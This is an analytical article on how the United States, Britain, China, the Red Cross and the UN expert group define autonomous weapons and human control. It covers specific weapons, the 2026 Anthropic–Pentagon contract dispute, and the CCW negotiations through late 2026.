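| Weapon | What it can reportedly do | How people have reportedly used it | Category under the US definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Detect a radar and attack it | Users choose the search area but not the radar | Autonomous |
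| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Strike with precision, with a human operator in full control, according to its maker | Government forces in Libya used it against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator | Disputed |
| Altius 600 and 700 (United States) | Recognise and track targets and hunt in groups | An operator decides whether to attack each target | Semi-autonomous as used |
| V2U (Russia) | Find, select and attack a target using AI, with no operator | Russia deployed it in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Autonomous, if the report is correct |

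Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The case is stronger than that, because "any enemy radar in this area" is a class of target, not a specific group. A user could make the Harpy behave like a semi-autonomous weapon by sending it to a place with only one radar. Similarly, the Pentagon counts homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will encounter only the intended target. But the Harpy was built to search, so it would still need senior approval if the Pentagon wanted to buy it.

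The Kargu-2 became famous because of a 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the civil war in Libya. Some analysts inferred from the report that the drone had operated as a fully autonomous weapon, which its maker, STM, disputed. The missing data link does not settle the question. Many homing missiles have no link to anyone after launch, but they are semi-autonomous because a person picked the target first. The classification of the attacks in Libya depends on whether an operator picked out a particular convoy before the drone flew off alone or only sent it to look for convoys. The public account in Just Security is compatible with both.

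It is unclear whether the Altius needs an operator's permission to attack. Anduril, the American company that makes it, has marketed it as a drone that can carry out the whole mission while an operator "on the loop" supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator has to make the final decision to attack or abort. That puts the operator in the loop and makes the drone semi-autonomous in use. If the Pentagon also intended the drone to have a mode in which the operator only supervises, the drone would need senior approval, unless it was defending a base or vehicle in one of the exempt ways.

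The V2U would be the clearest example of an autonomous weapon among the four, but the evidence comes from Ukraine's intelligence service. Ukraine is well placed to examine drones that land on its territory, though it is at war with Russia and has reasons to present Russian weapons as alarming. Examining a wreck may also reveal what software was on board but not which functions its operators had switched on.

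Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because of its technical capacity and partly because people choose to let it act. This describes US policy well and explains why assurances about it do not satisfy everyone. Engineers may need years to make a drone able to choose targets, but a commander might then be able to turn that ability on with an order or a software update. The Pentagon tries to prevent this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category and by requiring a new review when engineers make an existing weapon autonomous, but these safeguards depend on the organisation that wants to use the weapon.

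### The tanks that scatter

Just Security also describes a case that tests the idea of a specific target group. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up and taken cover. The question is whether the drones may look for them one by one.

At launch, the drones are clearly semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected a specific target group. One of the Pentagon's examples of such a group is a particular formation of tanks. The drones are still semi-autonomous if they divide up the tanks among themselves.

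After the formation scatters, the operator's choice still applies if another aircraft has followed every tank since the first sighting and passes on their positions, because the group still has the same members. If nobody has been watching, the tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres, since a tank averaging 30 kilometres an hour could have gone 10 kilometres before the drones took off. Drones searching this area can recognise the right model of tank, but they can't tell whether a given tank was in the formation. It might belong to another unit, or its crew might have abandoned it weeks ago. The drones are then looking for a type of target instead of the group the operator chose, and the Pentagon does not accept a type of target as a selection.

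Just Security describes it as uncertain whether the swarm should be allowed to continue. The directive gives more guidance here than the article suggests, because it requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its users intended. The brigade intended to attack a formation at a known place. If the drones cannot do that, they must break off or ask an operator. An operator who still has a video link can look at each tank and make a new selection. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drones should break off the attack.

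A commander might object that this rule lets tanks escape, since they usually scatter when they see drones coming. The brigade could instead plan from the start for the drones to search a wider area by themselves. The Pentagon would consider this lawful if the weapon and the attack met the usual legal tests, but the drones would then be autonomous weapons and need senior approval. The brigade cannot avoid that approval by naming a formation it expects to scatter and then letting the drones search more widely.

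Some cases fall between following every tank and searching blindly. If the drones arrive only two minutes after the sighting and find six tanks of the right model within a kilometre of the original spot, heading away from it, the tanks are almost certainly the same six. The Pentagon already accepts this kind of inference for homing missiles. It asks crews to maximise the probability that the seeker finds only the selected target, but it doesn't specify how high that probability must be. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should say more about such cases. A minimum probability would be hard to calculate in battle, so it might be more practical to limit how long a selection remains valid without anyone watching the target.

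### Deveraux's rules for using autonomous weapons

Deveraux thinks that this kind of question shows what is missing. In his view, the Pentagon has explained how to get permission to develop an autonomous weapon, but not what a commander must do before using one. He proposes rules of four kinds:

1. Certification: the armed services train and certify the people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons, and put one organisation in charge of the training.
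2. Authority: the Pentagon specifies which commanders may release which weapons. A division or a joint task force might control those that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion controls less controversial ones.
3. Restrictions: staff complete a checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, the area of attack, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and which targets it may attack.
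4. Accountability: units report and investigate mistakes, and share what they learn through a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents.

For the scattered tanks, the checklist would have required the brigade to decide before launch whether the drones could search, how far and for how long. The brigade might have let them search for ten minutes within three kilometres, limited their targets to tracked vehicles and kept them away from a village. Lawyers and superiors could examine those decisions before the attack, and investigators could do so afterwards. Deveraux also suggests that the Pentagon could forbid autonomous weapons to attack people, or wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones, though he prefers to have most restrictions depend on the circumstances of the mission.

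His checklist would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific, but he also wants to make the standard easier to meet. He argues that certified staff have exercised appropriate judgment if they have completed the planning process for a lawful attack. That is reasonable when they know a lot about the area and the weapon acts soon afterward. It is less convincing for one of his examples, in which autonomous weapons find enemy command posts by looking for tents that give off strong radio signals. A field hospital may look much the same, and one could move into the area after the plan was made, however good the planning.

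Deveraux bases the proposal on the claim that "a human is always in the loop". He reasons that people design the weapon, give it its mission and decide when to use it. He would redefine the loop to include all of this, so that by definition no weapon could be outside human control. Like General Breedlove's argument, this sets a test that nobody can fail. The rules can be justified without this claim. If autonomous weapons can escape human control in some circumstances, armed forces have more reason to limit how long and how far the weapons may search.

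### The quarrel over "fully autonomous weapons"

In early 2026 the wording of this policy became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon's leadership had ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

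Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the two former Pentagon officials, argued in an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article that the rupture was partly about definitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked about "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon prefers "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's definition doesn't include the word "fully", so a supplier and an official could use nearly the same words and still disagree about what a contract allowed.

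Suppose a battery defends an air base against drones, and its software selects and fires at them while a crew watches, ready to stop it. US policy classifies the battery as an autonomous weapon system but exempts it from senior review. If "fully autonomous" means that nobody can intervene, a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not affect the battery. If the phrase means the same as the Pentagon's term, as it does in the Just Security article, the ban would cover the battery, a kind of defensive weapon that American forces have relied on for decades. Under either reading, the ban would still allow the military to use a model to identify vehicles for an operator who then selects the targets.

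An agreed definition would have shown both sides exactly which weapons they disagreed about, but it might not have ended the quarrel, because it would not have settled their other disagreement, over who should decide which weapons to allow. The Pentagon's policy allows autonomous weapons after a review, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy whenever it likes. A supplier's ban would forbid some of the same weapons even after the review had approved them, and the Pentagon could not lift it alone. Allowing "any lawful use" would leave the decision to the government, within the limits of the law.

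In June, President Trump took the Pentagon's side of that question in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered national security agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on. With some exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

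### Plans to rewrite the policy

In the same memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest published policy. The Pentagon was also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command that was meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

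The president's instructions do not make clear whether the new definitions should be looser or stricter. He complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", which suggests a lighter review. But he also required every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which he defined as the ability to monitor the system and take corrective action as needed. Under a strict reading, this requirement would be difficult to meet for any AI weapon that operates beyond its operator's radio range, but the words "as needed" allow the Pentagon to interpret it more loosely.

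The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of the policy into law. On 10 June 2026 it finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association. The current directive requires only a design that allows them to do so. The committee also specified what such judgment needs:

- operators can supervise the system
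- they can intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control
- the system gives them enough data to monitor it
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

If Congress enacted these conditions without exceptions, it would come close to requiring a human on the loop. The Harpy and the old Tomahawk anti-ship missile would probably not meet the conditions, since their users cannot supervise them while they search for targets. The committee would also set up a register of failures and near misses, much as Deveraux proposed, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Yet it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and did not set out to stop autonomous weapons. It also gave much of the responsibility for testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds.

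In October, Horowitz and Kahn criticised the draft for regulating the Pentagon's use of AI in dozens of pages of minute detail. Detailed rules in a statute would be harder to correct than a directive if the technology changed. But Congress would have to vote on any change, which appeals to anyone who worries that the Pentagon could quietly loosen its own standard.

Both efforts focus on the weapon, an approach that some analysts think is already out of date. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Horowitz and Kahn would keep such software separate from weapons. A wider definition would subject targeting software to the review from which it is now exempt, but it would also extend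 the already broad term "autonomous weapon" to programs that cannot fire. The Pentagon could instead keep its definition and write a separate rule for targeting software that sets how much time and information people need before they approve a target.

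## What other states and the UN talks mean by autonomy and control

The most common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. Under that definition, a weapon only has to be able to select and engage targets by itself. Britain and China have required much more before they call a weapon autonomous. Both own weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous, yet both have spoken against autonomous weapons as they define them.

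Since 2014, governments have argued about what autonomy and control mean at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. Work (2021) wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks. The governments had found it easier to agree on human responsibility, and in 2019 they accepted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, whatever the weapon is called.

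### Britain's machine that understands orders

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would perceive its surroundings, consider several courses of action and choose one that achieved what its commander wanted. People might still oversee it, but it would not depend on them. The ministry expected it to understand a situation as well as a human does. It called systems that followed programmed rules "automated", however complicated the rules were.

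Suppose a commander orders a unit to stop the enemy from crossing a river. A good officer knows that the purpose is to protect the town on the other side, and will leave the bridge alone if the enemy turns back. A machine would have to reason in the same way to be autonomous in the British sense. Almost no real weapon meets this standard. The Harpy compares radar signals with the ones it has been programmed to attack, but does not understand why anyone wants the radars destroyed. The Phalanx gun, which the Royal Navy also uses, does not meet the standard either.

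A definition this demanding makes it easy to promise restraint. The British government has said repeatedly that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it gave up little by saying so when nobody could have built one. The definition may also exclude existing systems less clearly than it seemed to in 2011, because software that works out what a loosely worded request means is now common, and people could disagree about whether it "understands" the request.

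In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that Britain's definition was out of step with those of most other governments. In December 2023 a second Lords committee proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator. The government declined to adopt an official definition. It relies instead on its 2022 policy on military AI, under which weapons are unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In September 2026 Britain also joined a consensus among the CCW's members on a description of autonomous weapons that does not require the machine to understand anything.

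### China's five characteristics

China defines the weapons it opposes, rather than autonomous weapons in general. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
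3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation and the target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expected.

A weapon presumably needs all five to count as unacceptable, because lethality alone would rule out every rifle. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, so banning this category would take away almost nothing an army could lawfully use.

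Under China's scheme, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time and they can comply with the laws of war. Some weapons are therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable. A munition that nobody can recall, but that attacks only radars and never learns, lacks the last two characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, yet it is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it. This gap matters in practice because China bought the Harpy, which fits that description.

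### The Red Cross's definition

In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon but does not choose the specific target. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a tank.

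The ICRC's functional definition depends on what happens without a person, regardless of the machine's intelligence, so it includes mines and Phalanx guns. The ICRC can define the category this broadly because it does not want to ban everything in it. It proposes two bans, one on weapons with unpredictable effects and one on weapons that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target, on how long and how widely the weapon may operate, and on the situations in which anyone may use it. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

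| Definition | What the machine must do | What the human still does | Does a radar-hunting loitering munition count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 | Understand the purpose of an order and choose how to achieve it | Gives the order, and may oversee the machine | No, it only matches signals |
| China, 2022 ("unacceptable" weapons) | Kill regardless of the target, learn beyond expectations, and be impossible to stop | Starts it | No, it attacks only radars and does not learn |
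| Red Cross, 2021 | Detect something that fits a profile and apply force to it | Activates it and accepts or sets the profile, but does not choose the specific target | Yes |
| United States, 2023 | Select and engage targets once activated | Activates it, and may supervise it | Yes |

Officials from Britain, China and the Red Cross could all have condemned autonomous weapons in the same meeting without agreeing on whether any weapon in service was autonomous.

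### "Meaningful human control"

One way around this problem is to leave autonomy undefined and specify what people have to do. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed this in a 2013 paper on UK government policy, which called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

It started from two judgments, both presented as widely shared. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding what is going on, is not really in control. This second judgment also applies beyond autonomous weapons, for example to an analyst who approves a targeting program's recommendations without looking at them properly.

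Heather Roff, who measured the autonomy of 284 weapons, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 described the content of the phrase in a 2016 briefing paper. They proposed four elements:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and the context in which it will operate.
3. A human exercises judgment and acts in time, and someone can intervene in time.
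4. People are accountable to a certain standard.

The Harpy shows how the elements could apply. It does reasonably well on the first, because it may well be reliable, and on the fourth, because a commander is still accountable for what it hits. It does less well on the second. Its users know how it works and what they want it to do, but they know much less about the context, because it may attack hours after launch. It does badly on the third, because nobody can intervene once it is searching. A Phalanx does better on the second and third, because the crew can see what is around the ship and can stop the gun, though perhaps only after it has fired.

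How often a person must exercise control depends on what counts as an individual attack. If each strike is an attack, a weapon that destroys five radars in an afternoon makes five attacks, and a person must be able to judge each one. If the whole afternoon's operation is one attack, a commander could exercise control once, before launch. Roff and Moyes worried that armed forces would stretch the word this way, since the lawyer's duty to judge an attack would then apply to a larger and vaguer operation.

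Campaigners like the phrase "meaningful human control" for three reasons. They can demand it without first winning an argument about how clever a machine has to be, it does not go out of date when the technology changes, and governments can support it without giving up their missile defences, or at least without admitting that they might have to. Roff and Moyes preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", which ties the standard to circumstances, and to "effective" or "sufficient", which tie it to results. The ICRC has also adopted the phrase and used it in the title of its November 2026 appeal to governments (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

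The United States has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" for years and prefers its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 working paper for the CCW talks, the US delegation argued that focusing on control would obscure the real problem, which is whether a weapon does what its commander and operator intend. An operator who approves every strike by reflex has complete control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. A soldier who fires a homing missile gives up control of its flight and is therefore more likely to hit the right target.

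The Americans' first example is almost the same as Article 36's button-presser, so the two sides agree that a mechanical approval is worthless. They disagree about the opposite case, in which people think carefully beforehand but then cannot affect what happens. "Judgment" can describe a decision that a commander made three hours ago, while "control" suggests that somebody can still do something. A government that wants to keep the option of using weapons beyond radio range, or under heavy jamming, therefore has good reason to choose "judgment".

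### From "meaningful" to "mindful"

Critics of the term "meaningful human control" usually complain that nobody knows what it means. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, partly blames the word "meaningful" for the failure of more than a decade of talks. Some who want a total ban take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would be satisfied if an engineer had programmed part of the targeting years earlier. He thinks arguing over the word has only made it emptier.

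He also finds the standard too passive. An operator can have a responsible chain of command and a means of stopping the weapon without ever being obliged to use either. He proposes "mindful human control", which would require the user to be present, conscious and undistracted. Users would also have to monitor their own state of mind, noticing, for instance, whether they are exhausted or more willing to accept some kinds of target than others. The weapon's controls could help by making users think, for example by requiring them to check with another source that no civilians are nearby before approving an attack.

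This would help where a person approves each target, as with targeting software, but it would help less with weapons that find their targets after launch. A Harpy's crew could pay full attention and still not know who will be walking past the radar two hours later. It is also unclear how this would work for a ship's defensive gun, since Holland Michel writes that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act" and a crew facing a salvo of missiles has to rush.

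He calls the standard measurable. Investigators could find out how long someone looked at a screen and which checks they made, but they would struggle to establish whether that person's mind had wandered. He concedes that it may be too late to replace the word "meaningful", and suggests using mindfulness to test whether control is meaningful. The compulsory check for civilians is probably his most practical idea, and armed forces could introduce it whichever word they use.

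### The UN group's description

The CCW's members turned their informal discussions into a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

In paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", with "loss of life" as a result.

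A Harpy appears to fit, since it finds and attacks a radar and can kill the people running it. The text does not require the machine to learn, understand its orders or be unstoppable. It is therefore much closer to the American and Red Cross definitions than to Britain's in 2011 or China's in 2022. Britain and China both welcomed the report, but they accepted it as a description for the purposes of the talks, and neither has committed to using it at home. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise stress that the group has characterised these weapons but not yet defined them.

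The GGE on LAWS has changed its description of autonomous weapons repeatedly. In November 2024 it provisionally described a system that could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By December 2025, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) had dropped the "or". A system now has to identify, select and engage a target without a person to fit the description, so a weapon that finds and recognises tanks but waits for an operator to choose one is outside it.

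The same draft specified that a system still counts as autonomous even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Several American officers had taken the opposite view, including General Selva and General Breedlove, who both counted such preparation as human involvement.

When the group met for its last week, on 31 August, the draft excluded systems for which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". This exclusion would protect ordinary homing missiles, much as the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category does. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that he had deliberately avoided the phrase "group of specific targets", which would have treated every member of the group as an individual target. Under his wording, a commander could select a column of tanks without identifying each one. His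 explanation appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the day's debate. Turkey's delegate would discuss changes to the paragraph only if the exclusion was kept in full.

On the same day, the US delegation asked to delete the words "functionally integrated" from the description of the components, add a mention of lethal force, and replace "human" with "human being". France opposed defining lethality because the laws of war contain no such concept. The final text reflects all three American requests, but in different wording. The reference to loss of life probably excludes few weapons, because the system only has to be capable of killing, and most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can also kill the people in it.

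The deletion of "functionally integrated" could matter more. Under the earlier wording, Sari explains, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one sensor may detect a target today and another tomorrow, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the text could make a surveillance radar part of a weapon because it might contribute to an attack, and lawyers might then have to review the radar as a weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

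The United States had proposed replacement wording in which at least the functions would be integrated, but the group did not adopt it. The resulting description may therefore be wider than the United States wanted.

South Africa wanted the definition to refer to systems that can "positively identify" a target, in order to make identification more certain. This wording would have exempted any weapon too crude to identify its targets reliably, and people have most reason to restrict those weapons. Positive identification would be a sensible requirement in a rule about when a weapon may be used.

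### What the group requires of people

The group's December 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the Americans' "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", and "context-appropriate" is very like the British adjective. By the last week, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment". Britain preferred this order because, in its view, states put controls on a system while only a human can exercise judgment. The African group wanted judgment to come first and to guide control. Turkey wanted to restore a sentence explaining that human control need not be constant or direct.

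The draft's practical measures, which overlap a good deal with Roff and Moyes's four elements, matter more than the order of its nouns.

| Roff and Moyes's element | Corresponding measures in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable technology | Realistic testing, and no significant change to the mission by the system itself, including through learning during the operation |
| Accurate information for the user | Training, understandable controls, and limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements, so that people can anticipate the effects |
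| Timely judgment and intervention | A human assessment of the legal obligations, and a means of deactivating the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself |
| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, and investigation of incidents |

Because of the "and/or" in the third row, a munition that nobody can contact would satisfy this measure if it had a timer that destroyed it after two hours. The operator could not stop a mistaken attack in the meantime. The draft therefore allows limits set beforehand to take the place of supervision, as the United States has always argued they can.

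On 3 September the chair presented a revised version and explained what he had taken out, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. The largest cut was a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. He deleted it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it. Switzerland called the result the minimum that would allow the talks to move forward.

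### The autumn meetings

A week after the report's adoption, the CCW's members met to prepare their five-yearly review conference. Their reactions, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, showed that the shared description had settled little. Russia welcomed the report and said that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing.

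The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block the rest. Those opposed included Russia and the United States, which wanted voluntary norms. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

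The members agreed instead that the expert group would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that they would decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Any treaty from these talks would now be at least two years late.

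### Who gains from a wide or a narrow definition

If the talks lead to a ban, a narrow definition lets a government vote for it without giving up weapons it wants to keep. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not extend this to developing them, and its definition covered weapons that hardly anyone would want. Britain could make its promises under the 2011 definition without retiring any guns. Such definitions make a government less credible, because other governments can see what they leave out.

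Those who want restrictions mostly prefer a wide definition, so that no weapon is exempt because it is simple or because its owner promises to supervise it. But if everything under that definition were banned, navies would lose the guns that protect their ships, and few governments would sign. A wide definition therefore works only if the rules vary by weapon. France's delegate made this argument on 31 August, when she called for a broad, technology-neutral description and said that it implied no judgment about which systems to prohibit. Sri Lanka also called the description neutral, but wanted a separate and unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

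Governments with a particular weapon in mind tend to argue about the details. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 drone is made, worried that one of the measures might cause problems for systems that must keep some autonomy when an enemy jams their communications. Ukraine, which is fighting under such jamming, said that judgment and control were "not absolute" and that the wording had to take account of real combat. It added that an instrument will achieve little unless states are ready to accept it. This is a fair point, though following it gives the states with the most to lose a great deal of influence over the text.

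The campaigners' best-known term is "killer robots". Academics and journalists were already using it when Human Rights Watch put it in the title of a report in November 2012, days before the Pentagon issued its directive. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the following spring. The term is easier to understand than "lethal autonomous weapon systems", and it contains the moral objection. News agencies still use it, but with some distance, as when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed it to the weapons' critics.

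The label "killer robots" also causes problems for the people who use it. Horowitz and Kahn complain that speakers treat it as interchangeable with half a dozen official terms, and that listeners may imagine anything from a cruise missile that flies without GPS to a Terminator that decides whom to kill. Most people probably picture something closer to the Terminator, which roughly fits Britain's 2011 definition and is very different from a mine or a radar-guided gun. Campaigners who want a wide definition are therefore using a phrase that suggests a narrow one. A defence minister can honestly deny that the navy has any killer robots, but would have to mention the Phalanx if asked whether any of its weapons can select and engage targets without an operator.

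## How names have affected what armed forces accept

In 2012 the Defense Science Board argued that misconceptions about autonomy were slowing its adoption. If the word itself puts people off, programmes with reassuring names should have done better since then than programmes called "autonomous". The Pentagon has used both kinds of name, but the programmes also differed in technology, money and political backing, so their results alone can't show whether the names mattered. The reasons people gave when a programme stalled or grew may help show this.

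### "Human-machine teaming"

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, preferred a phrase that mentioned humans. He was promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use new technology to restore the American lead over rivals such as China and Russia. In September 2015, he told a London audience that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming" (Defense News, *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy*, 2015). In collaboration, software helps a person decide, for instance by sorting radar tracks for a commander. In combat teaming, people fight alongside uncrewed vehicles, as when a pilot leads several drones. According to Breaking Defense (2015), the strategy depended on America's people, an advantage that China could not simply copy or steal.

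In a 2016 interview quoted by Perlongo (2016), Work said, "There's so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet," and compared the planned weapons to Iron Man rather than the Terminator. He promised that there would always be "a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. The same year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, he assured an Air Force audience that the aim was to enhance and speed up human control of forces, not to replace it.

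Anyone who heard only about "teaming" would have missed part of what Work wanted to buy. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation* lists the last of his five areas of focus as "better autonomous weapons". MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*, which summarises a talk he gave in December 2015, lists it as "semi-autonomous weapons" that can withstand electronic warfare. The difference matters because US policy is stricter about autonomous weapons than about semi-autonomous ones. Both versions are summaries by other people, so Work may not have been inconsistent.

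Some evidence suggests that the approach worked. ExecutiveGov reported that by November 2015 the Pentagon had started investing in teaming and collaboration. In May 2017 Work told an AI conference that the military widely agreed that AI, robotics and human-machine teaming would change how people wage war, according to Breaking Defense (2017). But he was not a neutral judge of his own strategy's popularity, and officers could agree with that prediction without caring about the name.

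Other leaders of the period used the word "autonomy" and made the same promise about it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*, General Selva describes the future of military autonomy as algorithms "helping us do what we do better". In the same article, Defense Secretary Ash Carter says that a human being will always be in charge of the decision to use force. If officers were reassured, the promise may have reassured them more than the phrase did.

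### ATLAS, before and after the headlines

In February 2019 the US Army posted a notice on a federal contracting website about the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS. It wanted software to help the crews of tanks and other fighting vehicles spot targets and aim at them. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) reprints the Army's request for papers on "autonomous target acquisition technology" that would let vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand.

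Inside Defense, a trade publication, quoted much of this in an item about an industry event. Quartz, a general news site, ran the headline "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines". Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, said that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was essentially the UN definition of lethal autonomy.

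The Army wrote the notice in military jargon. "Engage" can mean anything from destroying something to talking to somebody, and officers in Iraq called tea with a tribal elder a "key leader engagement". "Lethality" can refer to anything that makes a weapon more effective, such as a better infrared sensor on a tank. An insider could therefore read the notice as a request for an aiming aid. But a weapon that "engages" a target usually fires at it. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons uses the word this way, so the public's reading was understandable.

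Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, contacted the Army within hours of the notice's posting, before the press had reported on it, because he feared a "firestorm" of bad coverage. After the Quartz story, the Office of the Secretary of Defense "suggested" changes to the notice, an Army official said in Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). The Army also began drafting new talking points.

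The main change was an extra paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* prints in full.

| | What the Army wrote about ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Original notice | It wants autonomous technology for acquiring targets, linked to the controls that aim and fire the gun, so that vehicles can acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster |
| Added paragraph | Directive 3000.09 still applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons; the notice changes no policy; officials will check every use of machine learning against the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards |

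The Army did not write in the added paragraph that a soldier would fire the gun. It cited a directive that does not require a human in the loop, so a reader worried about who would pull the trigger learned little. Breaking Defense pointed out that the programme itself had not changed.

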